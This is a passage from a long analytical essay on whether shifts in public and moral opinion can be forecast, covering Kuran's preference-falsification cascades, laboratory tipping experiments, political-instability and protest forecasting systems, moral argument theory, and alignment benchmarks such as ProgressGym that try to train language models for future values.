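None of the preference-learning methods described earlier fits a separate term for social pressure. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) used list experiments to study AI models' answers, not those of human raters.

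A developer need not use the private term as the reward. In the study of sexuality, that term would have reflected more support for discrimination in hiring than the public term, so a developer might use it only to forecast what people may soon say.

### Why a hidden majority is not a forecast

Even if these methods measured private preferences perfectly, they would not reveal the thresholds at which people speak out, as Kuran's ten-person example illustrates. The pressure term doesn't reveal them either, because it measures pressure only at the present level of open dissent. Researchers can explore how the pressure would change by telling people different things about what others think, as Bursztyn and colleagues did when they led participants to believe that Trump was more popular. But these experiments estimate an average response, while a cascade can depend on whether one particular person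 has a threshold of 10 or 20 percent. List experiments and randomized response are especially ill-suited to finding that person, because they protect respondents by making it impossible to recover individual answers.

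## Whether the timing of a cascade can be predicted

Kuran argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) that if one person's threshold can decide whether a whole society begins to dissent, forecasters who can't measure thresholds should expect surprises.

### Why Kuran expects more surprises

A government's hidden opponents know no more about one another's thresholds than outsiders do, so a cascade can surprise even them. An error too small for any survey to detect can make a forecast of calm badly wrong.

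In a French-language review of the debate, Chazel connects Kuran's theory with the idea that events with drastic consequences need not have equally important causes. Nikki Keddie helped launch this idea using the example of Iran. Chazel gives the thesis some credit because too much remains uncertain beforehand, especially whether people will mobilize.

The Arab uprisings began after a Tunisian vegetable seller, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire following a humiliating encounter with the police, according to Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*. Such humiliations are common, and someone who heard about this one that day would have had little reason to expect several dictators to lose power. Intelligence agencies have far better sources, but neither the KGB nor the CIA expected the Shah of Iran to fall, according to Kuran.

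By Kuran's own test, a model that predicted when and where revolutions occur would refute his thesis. One correct prediction would not be enough, because when many people make forecasts, somebody will be right by luck. A revolution that surprises forecasters does not prove Kuran right either, since their methods might have been poor. A convincing refutation would require a model whose predictions were fixed in advance and repeatedly correct, with few false alarms.

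A model could fail this test and still be useful, because it could estimate the risk of a cascade without predicting its date. Suppose a society is ready to tip, and each year has a 10 percent chance of an incident that sets off a cascade. Someone who knows this can say that a cascade within seven years is slightly more likely than not. But no single year has more than a 10 percent chance, and there is a 35 percent chance that no cascade will happen for a decade.

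Gradual change allows a somewhat better forecast. In the bell-curve example, dissent can no longer stay at its low level once the mean threshold falls to about 35.5 percent. If the mean is now 40 percent and falls by one point a year, it will reach that level in four and a half years. If the estimate of the current mean could be off by two points in either direction, the forecast widens to between two and a half and six and a half years, and an incident could still set off the cascade sooner.

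### Tipping in the laboratory

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested a threshold model in a setting where the researchers knew almost everything that Kuran's forecaster does not know. They divided 1,020 students into 54 experimental societies, most with 20 members. In every period, a computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue. Two people who chose different colors both paid a penalty, which was larger for the person whose color was rarer in the society. The first people to abandon blue therefore paid the largest penalties.

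In each period, anyone who still earned more from blue then had a 10 percent chance of switching to earning more from green, as Efferson (2021) explains in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the experiment. Nobody could predict when a particular person's preference would switch, but the share of preferences that had switched was easy to predict, at about half after seven periods and 77 percent after 14. The participants knew how the process worked, so they had no reason to think that most others still preferred blue.

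Andreoni and colleagues derived each person's threshold for moving to green:

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p

Here b is the net benefit of choosing the color one prefers, p is the maximum penalty for a mismatch, and γ is the number of rounds by which a person expects their own move to green to speed up the change.

Suppose b/p is 0.4. Someone who thinks their choice will make no difference has a γ of 0 and a threshold of 0.5 − 0.2, or 30 percent. Someone who expects to bring the change forward by one round has a threshold of 10 percent. If they expect to bring it forward by two rounds, the threshold is −10 percent, which means they are willing to go first.

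Andreoni and colleagues call the threshold at γ = 0 the society's tipping threshold, because once that many people have changed, even those who don't believe they can influence others have a reason to follow. Their simulations predicted that societies with a tipping threshold below 35 percent would almost always change, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero above that level.

The drop is steep because few people are willing to go first when b/p is low. From the participants' choices, the researchers estimated that γ had a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ follows a bell curve with these values, about 55 percent of people who prefer green would go first when the tipping threshold is 30 percent. When the threshold is 43 percent, only about 1 percent would, because going first would require a γ of about 6.

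Six societies took part in each of nine conditions:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 percent | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30 percent | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23 percent | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40 percent on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which color people prefer | 43 percent | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43 percent | 4 of 6 |
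| Ten members instead of 20 | 43 percent | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading a successful change | 43 percent | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback about others' choices | 43 percent | 1 of 6 |

These counts come from the 2020 working paper. In their 2021 summary on VoxEU, the researchers report that ten of the 12 societies with a poll or information about preferences changed, one more than in the working paper. The published version, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021), has the same overall result, with the model right in 96 percent of cases.

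That figure means the model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The only miss must have been the society that kept choosing blue despite a tipping threshold of 23 percent, since the model predicted change there. This accuracy is impressive, but it measures whether the model predicted that people would have abandoned blue by the last five periods, not when they would do so.

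The other five conditions show how much the forecast depended on expectations. All 30 of these societies had a tipping threshold of 43 percent, so anyone who relied on the 35 percent cutoff would have predicted no change in any of them and been wrong about 16. Andreoni and colleagues can explain the poll's effect by supposing that it more than quadrupled γ from its baseline level. But they inferred this increase from what the societies did, so a forecaster could not have used it without a trial run.

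The poll took place in period 14 and changed nobody's payoffs. Participants could already have worked out that most people probably preferred green, whereas the information in the Saudi experiment corrected a mistake. The poll may have worked by giving everyone a moment at which to expect others to move. If so, cascades could be more likely on dates when people learn the same thing together, such as those of referendums or court rulings, though a forecaster still couldn't tell from this which dates will start one.

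When participants set the penalties themselves, preferences predicted the outcome even less well. People who still preferred blue first chose high penalties. Those who had come to prefer green then chose high penalties too, to avoid the cost of a messy transition. In five of the six societies, people kept choosing blue although nearly everyone would have preferred green.

### What the experimenters knew

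Andreoni and colleagues set b, p and the rate at which preferences drifted, but these quantities are not inputs to a preference model. Every society first settled on blue, so a model fitted to choices from the first few periods would have scored blue above green in all of them. It could not have distinguished the condition in which no society changed from the one in which all six did.

The reward model with separate private and pressure terms would come closer, because the two terms roughly correspond to b and p. The developer would still have to repeat the private measurements to estimate the drift, and would need another way to find out whether people think their own defection would matter.

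A related experiment suggests that the private measurements would be worth having. In *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021), everyone in a group begins by preferring option X and comes to prefer Y over time. A person earns

- H × the share of the group making the same choice, if the choice matches their private preference
- L × that share, if it does not

where H is larger than L. If we ignore the effect of a person's own choice on the shares, someone who has come to prefer Y does better by choosing it once the share choosing Y exceeds L / (H + L). With H = 3 and L = 1, the threshold is 25 percent. If L rises to 2, so that going along with the majority pays better, it is 40 percent.

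Duffy and Lafky found that the timing of the transition depended mainly on when the majority's private preferences switched. An observer who could see those preferences would therefore have had a reasonable idea of when behavior would change. However, a few groups under strong pressure kept choosing X after every member had come to prefer Y.

Stronger rewards for conformity delayed the transition but made it faster once it began. When these rewards were small, open disagreement started early and lasted a long time. Pressure to conform therefore hides the private change from forecasters who see only public choices, and leaves them less time between the first visible dissent and the end of the old norm.

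Participants in this experiment also knew how preferences would evolve and saw the group's choices. Duffy and Lafky describe another experiment, by Smerdon and colleagues, in which participants did not know that a different option would become more valuable halfway through. This is closer to life outside the laboratory, where people are not told when values begin to drift. The old behavior was more likely to persist when people were uncertain about others' preferences and the social rewards were strong.

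### How many committed dissenters it takes

If a particular share of dissenters were always enough to overturn a norm, a forecaster could watch for that share and ignore individual thresholds. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) is often cited for the figure of 25 percent. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly matched pairs saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name, gaining money if they succeeded and losing money if they failed. Every group soon settled on one name.

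The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21 percent or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 percent or more, most of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

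A simple model explains the result. Each person remembers a limited number of past encounters and picks the name that would have matched most often in them. With a memory of 12 encounters, the model puts the tipping point at 24.3 percent in large populations. A longer memory raises the tipping point, but it stays well below 50 percent. Centola and colleagues therefore stress that 25 percent is not a universal value. Earlier theories and observations had suggested anything from 10 to 40 percent.

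Andreoni and colleagues report that their threshold model also predicts the outcome in all ten of these groups. But the participants had no private attachment to either name and risked only a small loss of money, and the confederates never gave up. A survey showing that 25 percent of people oppose a norm doesn't show how many of them would keep opposing it if doing so hurt them, and ordinary preference data don't record this either.

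The timing of a cascade can be hard to predict even when the number of committed dissenters is known. In simulations reported in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, change took off within 150 time steps when the committed minority exceeded 25 percent. Below 19 percent, it did not take off within 50,000 steps. Between those levels, the delay depended heavily on the proportion of "explorers," who try alternatives more readily. An error of a few percentage points in estimating the minority could therefore turn a forecast of no change into one of almost immediate change.

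In the simulation of Kuran's theory in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, the likelihood of a cascade depended considerably more on how much the first dissenters' early followers knew about the rest of society than on how influential the dissenters were. Forecasters may therefore do better to study these followers than to concentrate on prominent dissidents.

Some societies may have no tipping point. Efferson gives the example of face masks in a pandemic, which some people wear as part of their identity and others refuse for the same reason. Thresholds then cluster at two extremes, and a cascade in one group can stop before it reaches the other group, or even strengthen that group's resistance. Since 2022, Republican support for same-sex marriage in the United States has fallen while Democratic support has held steady, which might reflect such a division. If so, a threshold estimated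 for the whole country would be misleading.

### Forecasting which countries are at risk

Outside the laboratory, forecasters have had some success identifying countries where instability is likely. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. It counts as instability civil wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a democracy or the Iranian Revolution. Its model used only four variables and was over 80 percent accurate in distinguishing countries that would become unstable two years later from those that would stay stable.

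The researchers compared each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year, a method common in medicine for studying rare diseases. They set the cutoff for predicting instability so that the model was equally likely to miss an outbreak and to raise a false alarm in a stable country. The type of political regime was the strongest predictor, ahead of economic conditions, demography and geography.

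If a model with 80 percent accuracy had the same error rates when applied to every country, most of its warnings would be false alarms, because outbreaks began in only 1.9 percent of the country-years observed. Out of 1,000 country-years, it would correctly flag about 15 of the 19 outbreaks and raise about 196 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its warnings would be correct. In practice the task would be harder still, because the comparison group left out countries that had just emerged from instability or were about to enter it.

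A warning that raises the estimated risk from 1.9 to 7 percent is useful to a government deciding where to send diplomats, but it is little help in predicting the year a particular regime will fall. Political institutions can stay the same for decades, so a model that depends on them may give a country the same warning year after year.

The model's accuracy also varies over time. *The Future is a Moving Target*, a later reassessment, finds that the model predicted best between 1995 and 2004, the period the original researchers used to test it on new data. The causes of instability may have changed, so accuracy in one decade does not guarantee accuracy in the next.

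Goldstone and colleagues also did not try to predict all the events Kuran had in mind. They did not count peaceful transitions to democracy as instability, which excludes several of the transitions from communism in Eastern Europe. A perfect score on their test would therefore not refute Kuran's thesis, even apart from the question of dates.

### Forecasting the date of a protest

Some systems forecast dates. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated system that began forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. Each of its roughly 40 warnings a day gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability. The system emailed the warnings to an American intelligence research agency as it produced them, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. A separate organization, MITRE, then compared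 them with protests reported in newspapers.

EMBERS did better than forecasts based only on how often protests usually happen, and it predicted the rise and fall in the number of incidents during Brazil's June 2013 protests. This meets part of Kuran's demand, since it predicted when and where people would protest. But protests in the region were frequent, and *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) reports hundreds a month across the countries studied. That gave the system many examples to learn from and made a correct forecast much less remarkable than one of a revolution. The same paper evaluates rare or significant events separately from regular ones and discusses protests that the system missed.

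EMBERS could name dates partly because organizers often announce them. Its planned-protest model searched news, blogs and social media for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It excluded Twitter posts that fewer than 20 people had shared. This is a sensible way to forecast protests, but it works because people have already made their intentions public, which the people whose silence makes a cascade surprising have not done.

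Other parts of the system used less direct signs. One tracked how posts on a topic spread from user to user. Another used exchange rates, counts of words related to protest, and the number of people using Tor, software that hides its users' identities and locations. A rise in Tor use might suggest that more people have something to hide, but it doesn't show what they are hiding or how many others would have to speak out before they did.

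Today's language models can interpret far more text than EMBERS could with its lists of phrases, which should make announced or half-announced events easier to find. They may also detect hints of private discontent that keyword searches miss. These abilities would improve estimates of risk, but they cannot recover a threshold that a person has never expressed and may not know.

Public coordination can make the date of even a sweeping change certain. Efferson recounts that drivers throughout Sweden moved from the left side of the road to the right at 5 a.m. on September 3, 1967. Anyone could have forecast this to the minute, because the government had chosen the time and every driver wanted to do what the others did.

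The Leipzig marches were harder to predict than this case, but they were not a complete surprise. By early October 1989, the demonstrations were taking place every Monday, so a system like EMBERS could easily have predicted one for October 9. To anticipate the cascade, it would also have had to predict that week's jump in turnout and the authorities' restraint. In August, before the marches along the ring road had begun, it would not have had even the Monday pattern to base a prediction on.

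## Forecasting moral opinion from trends and arguments

Many changes in moral opinion take decades and involve no cascade. The share of Americans who would let a woman have a legal abortion if she wants one rose from 35 percent in 1978 to 52 percent in 2018, as Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues report in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023). Support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent in 2018. A forecaster could extend such trends. Researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have tried to improve on this by explaining why opinion moves in one direction rather than the other.

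### Why some opinions gain ground

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) explain opinion change with moral argument theory, which starts from the idea that people occasionally change their minds when they hear an argument they find relevant. They assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with almost everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mainly sway conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if the widely accepted arguments support it better than they support the opposite opinion. For example, supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority, so support has the advantage.

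Suppose a society has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group holds the opinion with the advantage. Everyone hears an argument for the view of one randomly chosen person. An argument for the other side has a 10 percent chance of changing someone's mind, except that liberals have only a 6 percent chance of abandoning the advantaged opinion. In the first round:

- 250 liberals hear an argument for the advantaged opinion, which they do not yet hold, and 25 adopt it
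- 250 liberals who hold the advantaged opinion hear an argument against it, and 15 give it up
- 25 conservatives switch in each direction

Support rises to 51 percent among liberals and stays at 50 percent among conservatives. Because more liberals now hold the advantaged opinion, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for it in the next round, and their support begins to rise too.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, express this process in two equations:

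change among liberals = ds[a(1 − l)m − (1 − a)(1 − q)(l − c)]

change among conservatives = dsq(l − c)

Here l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, m is the share of the whole population who hold it, and q is the proportion of liberals. The variable a is the size of the advantage, d is the chance of hearing an argument, and s is the chance of being persuaded by it. The example uses a = 0.4, d = 1, s = 0.1 and q = 0.5. Opinion moves faster if the advantage is larger or there are more liberals.

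Baldassarri and Park's *Was There a Culture War?* also fits this pattern. It finds that both American parties have adopted more progressive views on moral issues, with Democrats moving first. The theory also predicts that the gap between liberals and conservatives will first widen and then narrow. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (2024) tested this and related predictions on 55 issues and generally confirmed them.

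This is a theory of conversion, in the sense used for earlier cases. Nobody in the model hides a preference or waits for others to speak first.

### Measuring an argument advantage

To measure an argument advantage, researchers ask people a yes-or-no moral question. Participants then see a list of general arguments, such as "someone is denied his or her rights," and tick those that support their own answer. They also tick the arguments they would expect from someone who disagrees.

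For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtract the share of participants who ticked it for "no" from the share who ticked it for "yes." The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes." If the differences for three arguments were 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, the advantage would be 0.2. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means "no" has the advantage.

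Men and women, old and young, and people on both sides of an issue give nearly the same scores. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) examined this agreement in the United States and Britain. The agreement could make the measure less vulnerable than an ordinary opinion question to people hiding their views, because they can still say which arguments supporters of those views use. Under a government that punishes criticism, though, people might avoid admitting that the other side has any arguments.

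### Three forecasts and a worked example

Strimling and colleagues compare three ways to forecast the share of people who hold an opinion. Two of them use log-odds, which keeps forecasts between 0 and 100 percent.

- No change: future y = present y
- Trend: future log-odds = present log-odds + c × years, where c is the opinion's average yearly change in the past
- Arguments: the same formula, but with c = α + β × argument advantage

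The researchers estimate α and β by comparing past trends with argument advantages across many issues. For forecasts from 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. The argument forecast therefore still uses past opinion to estimate how fast views change in general, but the arguments determine the direction and relative speed for each issue. This method can also forecast opinion on an issue with no earlier polls.

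Marijuana legalization provides an example. The 2018 General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, found that 61 percent thought marijuana should be legal and 31 percent thought it should not, according to AP-NORC's *Support for Marijuana Legalization Continues to Rise*. The method leaves out people who take neither side, so support starts at 61/92, or 66.3 percent. Suppose legalization has an argument advantage of 0.12. Then

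- the log-odds in 2018 are ln(0.663 / 0.337) = 0.677
- the yearly drift is 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.029
- the log-odds in 2021 are 0.677 + 3 × 0.029 = 0.763, or 68.2 percent

The same drift would bring support to about 73.5 percent in 2030.

### How well the method fits the past

Strimling and colleagues first tested the three methods on 63 moral questions from the GSS. They pretended to stand in an earlier year, forecast opinion in 2018, and averaged the squared errors, in percentage points:

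| Data up to | Arguments | Trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

The forecasts from 2010 had typical errors, after taking square roots, of about 4.5 points using arguments, 5.3 using trends and 6.7 assuming no change. Over two years, the argument method was no more accurate than the trend method. Opinion moves so little in that time that sampling error makes up much of the apparent change.

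Nobody could have made these argument forecasts in 2010, however, because the argument scores come mostly from research published in 2021. If people's sense of which arguments apply shifts along with their opinions, the scores partly reflect changes that happened after 2010. The agreement between supporters and opponents makes this less likely, but Strimling and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time. Many of the 63 questions are also close variants of one another, such as whether a communist or an atheist should be allowed to give a speech, so they provide fewer than 63 independent tests.

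The success of trend forecasts is also specific to moral issues. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2024), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, tested forecasts of how demographic change would affect elections since 1952 and found that even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of future demographics would have done poorly. Knowing how generations will replace one another is therefore not enough if groups change which parties they support.

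### The forecast for 2021

In a stricter test, Strimling and colleagues published their method and their forecasts for 102 opinions before the next GSS results came out. The pandemic delayed the survey until the winter of 2020–21, so they extended the forecasts by a year. The new survey included 60 of the 102 questions.

The argument forecast met the researchers' preset criterion for success because it beat the forecast of no change. But the margin was small, and the trend forecast did equally well. A 2022 press release from the Institute for Futures Studies, *The triumph of secular individualism*, nevertheless quotes Strimling as saying that the model did "considerably better than all known methods."

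Strimling and colleagues suspected that the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had disrupted opinion on some issues. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they left out 14 questions about the treatment of African Americans, police violence, and free speech for racists and for advocates of military rule. The argument forecast then did best. The errors on the 14 questions they left out follow from the other two rows:

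| Questions | Arguments | Trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| 46 without a link to the events | 15.7 | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| 14 with a link to the events | 76 | 67 | 70 |

The 14 questions matter most for studying sudden shifts, and on these the argument forecast was slightly worse than predicting no change. It did worst on free speech for people who want the military to run the country, where its typical error was about 13 points, compared with 11 points for predicting no change.

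The results for direction are similar. The argument forecast was right on 68 percent of all 60 questions (about 41) and 76 percent of the 46 (about 35), compared with 60 and 61 percent for the trend forecast. The argument forecast was therefore right on only about 6 of the other 14, no better than a coin toss.

Some opinions without an obvious link to either event also jumped. Judging from the published errors, support for legal marijuana rose by about 7.4 points, while the argument forecast was a rise of about 1.9, as in the worked example. Support reached roughly 74 percent, a level the example does not reach until after 2030. Approval of spanking children fell by about 11.6 points, against a forecast fall of 1.9. Both forecasts had the right direction but greatly underestimated the speed of the change.

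Changes to the survey may explain part of these jumps. The GSS replaced interviews in people's homes with a web questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent, so the 2021 respondents may have differed from those in 2018. Some of the 2021 respondents may also have been more candid without an interviewer.

### Forecasts and opinion since 2021

Because the drift is constant, the model predicts that each opinion will keep moving in the same direction until 2030. Later polls by other organizations offer a rough check, although they word their questions differently. The 2022 and 2024 editions of the GSS are harder to compare with the 2018 edition because they combined web questionnaires with face-to-face interviews, as NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) explains.

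We can apply the drift from the worked example to marijuana, using the figures in Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025* and again leaving out people without an opinion. Support in 2018 was 67 percent.

| Year | Forecast from arguments | Forecast of no change | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 percent | 67 percent | 69 percent |
| 2023 | 70 percent | 67 percent | 71 percent |
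| 2024 | 71 percent | 67 percent | 69 percent |
| 2025 | 72 percent | 67 percent | 66 percent |

The argument forecast was closer in the first two years, and the forecast of no change was closer in the last two. The reversal was much sharper among high school seniors. Drug Policy Facts' *Attitudes Toward Legalization of Marijuana Among US 12th Graders* shows that support rose from 15 percent in 1986 to 51 percent in 2022, then dropped to 38 percent by 2024. At the rate of drift in the worked example, support would take about 18 years to recover from that two-year drop.

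Support for same-sex marriage followed a similar course. It was 67 percent in 2018, according to Gallup (2024), so a forecast that it would rise from there was right for 2022 and 2024 but wrong for 2026, when it was 65 percent. That two-point drop could easily be noise, since support also dipped to 63 percent in 2019 and then recovered. The decline among Republicans is too large to dismiss as noise.

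Trends have also reversed on other issues. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, a 2026 report on 20 kinds of behavior, found that acceptance of five had dropped by six to nine points in a year. One was having a baby outside marriage, although the 2025 study found that widely accepted arguments favor approving of single motherhood. Gallup concludes that the long trend toward permissive attitudes has largely stalled or partly reversed, though most behaviors remain more acceptable than they were 25 years ago.

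Opinion on the death penalty has kept moving in the predicted direction. The share of Americans who find it morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2006 to a record low of 52 percent in 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New poll shows more Americans view the death penalty as morally unacceptable* (2026). The evidence on abortion is mixed. In PRRI's *New 50-State Survey Data* (2025), the share who want abortion illegal in all cases fell from 15 percent in 2010 to 8 percent in 2024. But in Gallup's surveys, the share who call abortion morally acceptable fell from 54 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026.

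Several of these reversals happened within a few years of one another and in the same direction. Independent errors on different issues would tend to cancel out, but a general turn against permissive views would make many forecasts wrong at once. Strimling and colleagues expect events to have only temporary effects, so the forecasts for 2030 may still prove right. However, their theory includes no time limit for a temporary effect, so it is hard to decide when a reversal counts against it.

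### A test in 94 societies

If widely accepted arguments drive moral change, opinion should move in similar directions around the world. The 2025 study tested this with repeated surveys on 33 issues in 94 societies, some dating to the 1980s. The researchers also asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments applied to each issue, and the two countries' scores were almost identical.

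Across all 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63. In the two smaller analyses planned in advance, it was 0.87 for 10 issues and 0.54 for 15. Opinion also moved faster toward the advantaged side in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm and fairness than on those about authority, loyalty and purity.

Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage, 0.57, and rose fastest, by about 0.65 in log-odds per decade. At that rate, acceptance that started at 30 percent would reach 45 percent in ten years.

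The clearest failure was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had an advantage of 0.47, yet support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration may have raised concerns about its economic and social consequences, which moral arguments do not capture. This resembles the American reversal on immigration, where people's answers depended on current policy and conditions.

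Another miss concerned the view that parents may be justified in beating their children, which had a disadvantage of 0.28 but became somewhat more common across the 35 countries with data. The Institute for Futures Studies had predicted in 2022 that acceptance of corporal punishment would soon be marginal in the United States and elsewhere.

This study explains changes that had already happened, so it doesn't add a second true forecast to the one for 2021, but it makes the American results less likely to be a coincidence. The direction of slow change seems partly predictable, at least for moral issues. Economic opinion may work differently, and a policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies advises against using the model for economics or technology.

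### Why steady drift cannot produce a jump

Even when the model predicts the right direction, its formula cannot predict a sudden shift. The largest possible argument advantage is 1, which with a β of 0.24 would raise support for an opinion from 50 to 56 percent in a year. Real advantages are much smaller. No argument score could therefore have led the model to predict a fall as large as the one in 2025 in the share of Americans who wanted less immigration.

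An ordinary preference model cannot forecast even slow change, because it has no term for time. Developers could estimate a trend if they recorded when people made each choice, or they could use argument scores to estimate a yearly drift. The Bradley-Terry score gap is already in log-odds, so they could add the drift to it directly. If 90 percent of people prefer answer A today and the drift is −0.05 a year, the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.7 in ten years, and the predicted share falls to 85 percent. But the argument scores would have to come from a separate survey, because records of people's choices do not show which arguments they think could justify each side.

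The theory also assumes that people hear arguments for both sides. People who conceal an opinion usually withhold the arguments for it too, so the gradual drift may slow or stop even if the opinion has a large advantage. The planned analyses in the 2025 study excluded societies with severe restrictions on speech. The broader analysis included them but also covered more issues, so the difference in results cannot be used to isolate the effect of censorship on the drift. The evidence for predictable moral change is therefore weakest for societies like East Germany before 1989, where a forecaster would have needed it most.

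## Language models and alignment methods tested on changing values

Argument scores require a separate survey, but language models are already trained on vast numbers of arguments and centuries of evidence about how opinions changed. They might therefore learn from text alone where values are heading. Researchers have tried to use this knowledge to train AI systems for future values and to predict survey results.

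### Training for future values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to train AI systems for values that people do not yet hold. They worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems trained on today's values reinforce those values and make moral mistakes harder to correct.

The framework uses texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, the researchers trained two sizes of Llama 3, an existing language model, on texts from that century. These models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers give them a moral questionnaire and train another AI model on the answers, one century at a time.

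In the "follow" task, this other model should match the values of the current century. In the "predict" task, it gets more points for resembling later centuries. Qiu and colleagues describe a model's values with 19 scores, such as how strongly it opposes deception, and measure how closely two sets of scores point in the same direction. A perfect result is 8 on the follow task and 45 on the predict task.

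The simplest methods train on the current century's answers, so they can only follow. The alternative is to extrapolate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The label is +1 if the historical model prefers A and −1 if it prefers B. If the labels for the last three centuries are a, b and c, second-order extrapolation draws a parabola through them and reads off its value two centuries ahead:

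predicted label = 3a − 8b + 6c

The differences between labels give the same result. The labels −1, −1, +1 change by 0 and then by 2, so the change has grown by 2. If it keeps growing by 2, the next changes are 4 and 6, which take the label to 5 and then to 11. The label's sign determines which answer the AI model should learn to prefer. Its size determines how many copies of the comparison go into the training data, up to five.

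| Labels in the last three centuries | Predicted label | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | One copy favoring B |
| −1, −1, +1 | +11 | Five copies favoring A |
| −1, +1, +1 | −5 | Five copies favoring B |

In the bottom row, people adopted A and kept it, but the method predicts a strong return to B because the parabola bends back. The top row matters more for sudden shifts, because if a label has never changed, the method predicts that it never will. A label records only which answer is preferred, so a preference for B could weaken from overwhelming to marginal without affecting the forecast.

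The results on the predict task were mixed. These are the best scores for each approach, out of 45:

| Training method | Following | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, with a reward model | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| DPO, without a separate reward model | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped with a reward model, but the highest score came from a method that made no forecast. Even the gain with a reward model may have had little to do with forecasting, because second-order extrapolation also beat following on the follow task, by 6.8 to 4.3, where looking ahead should be no advantage. Repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and a round that failed completely scored zero. Qiu and colleagues think second-order extrapolation did well because it was more stable, and they call all these results exploratory.

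Century-long steps are also far too long to test sudden change. The Leipzig marches grew to their peak in six weeks, and even the rise in support for same-sex marriage took only 26 years. A reversal that took a week and one that took 90 years could produce the same two labels. Llama 3 had also been trained on modern text before the researchers trained it on old texts, so even the 13th-century model contained some information about later periods. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and that extrapolation cannot account for entirely new moral concepts.

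Later studies have examined much shorter periods but did not forecast values. In the kidney experiment, Keswani and colleagues also trained models on each participant's choices. The models' error rates grew over time for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules were unstable. Other researchers have built historical models with no modern text in their training data, which solves one of ProgressGym's problems.

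### Filling in missing years

Repeated surveys allow tests over years instead of centuries. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The model represents the question, the respondent and the year by 50 numbers each. A language model sets the question's initial numbers, so questions with similar meanings start with similar numbers. The model combines all three sets of numbers to estimate the probability that the respondent would agree. Averaging these probabilities over a year's respondents gives an estimate for the population.

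To test the model, Kim and Lee removed all the answers to some questions in some years and had it predict the share of people who agreed:

| Missing year | Average error |
|---|---|
| Between years in which the survey asked the question | 3.4 points |
| Before the survey first asked the question | 4.6 points |
| After the survey last asked the question | 4.9 points |

The last case is called forecasting, but it is easier than predicting the future. A model predicting support for same-sex marriage in 2010, for example, would still be trained on what the 2010 respondents said about hundreds of other matters, while someone making a forecast in 2008 would have had no answers from 2010.

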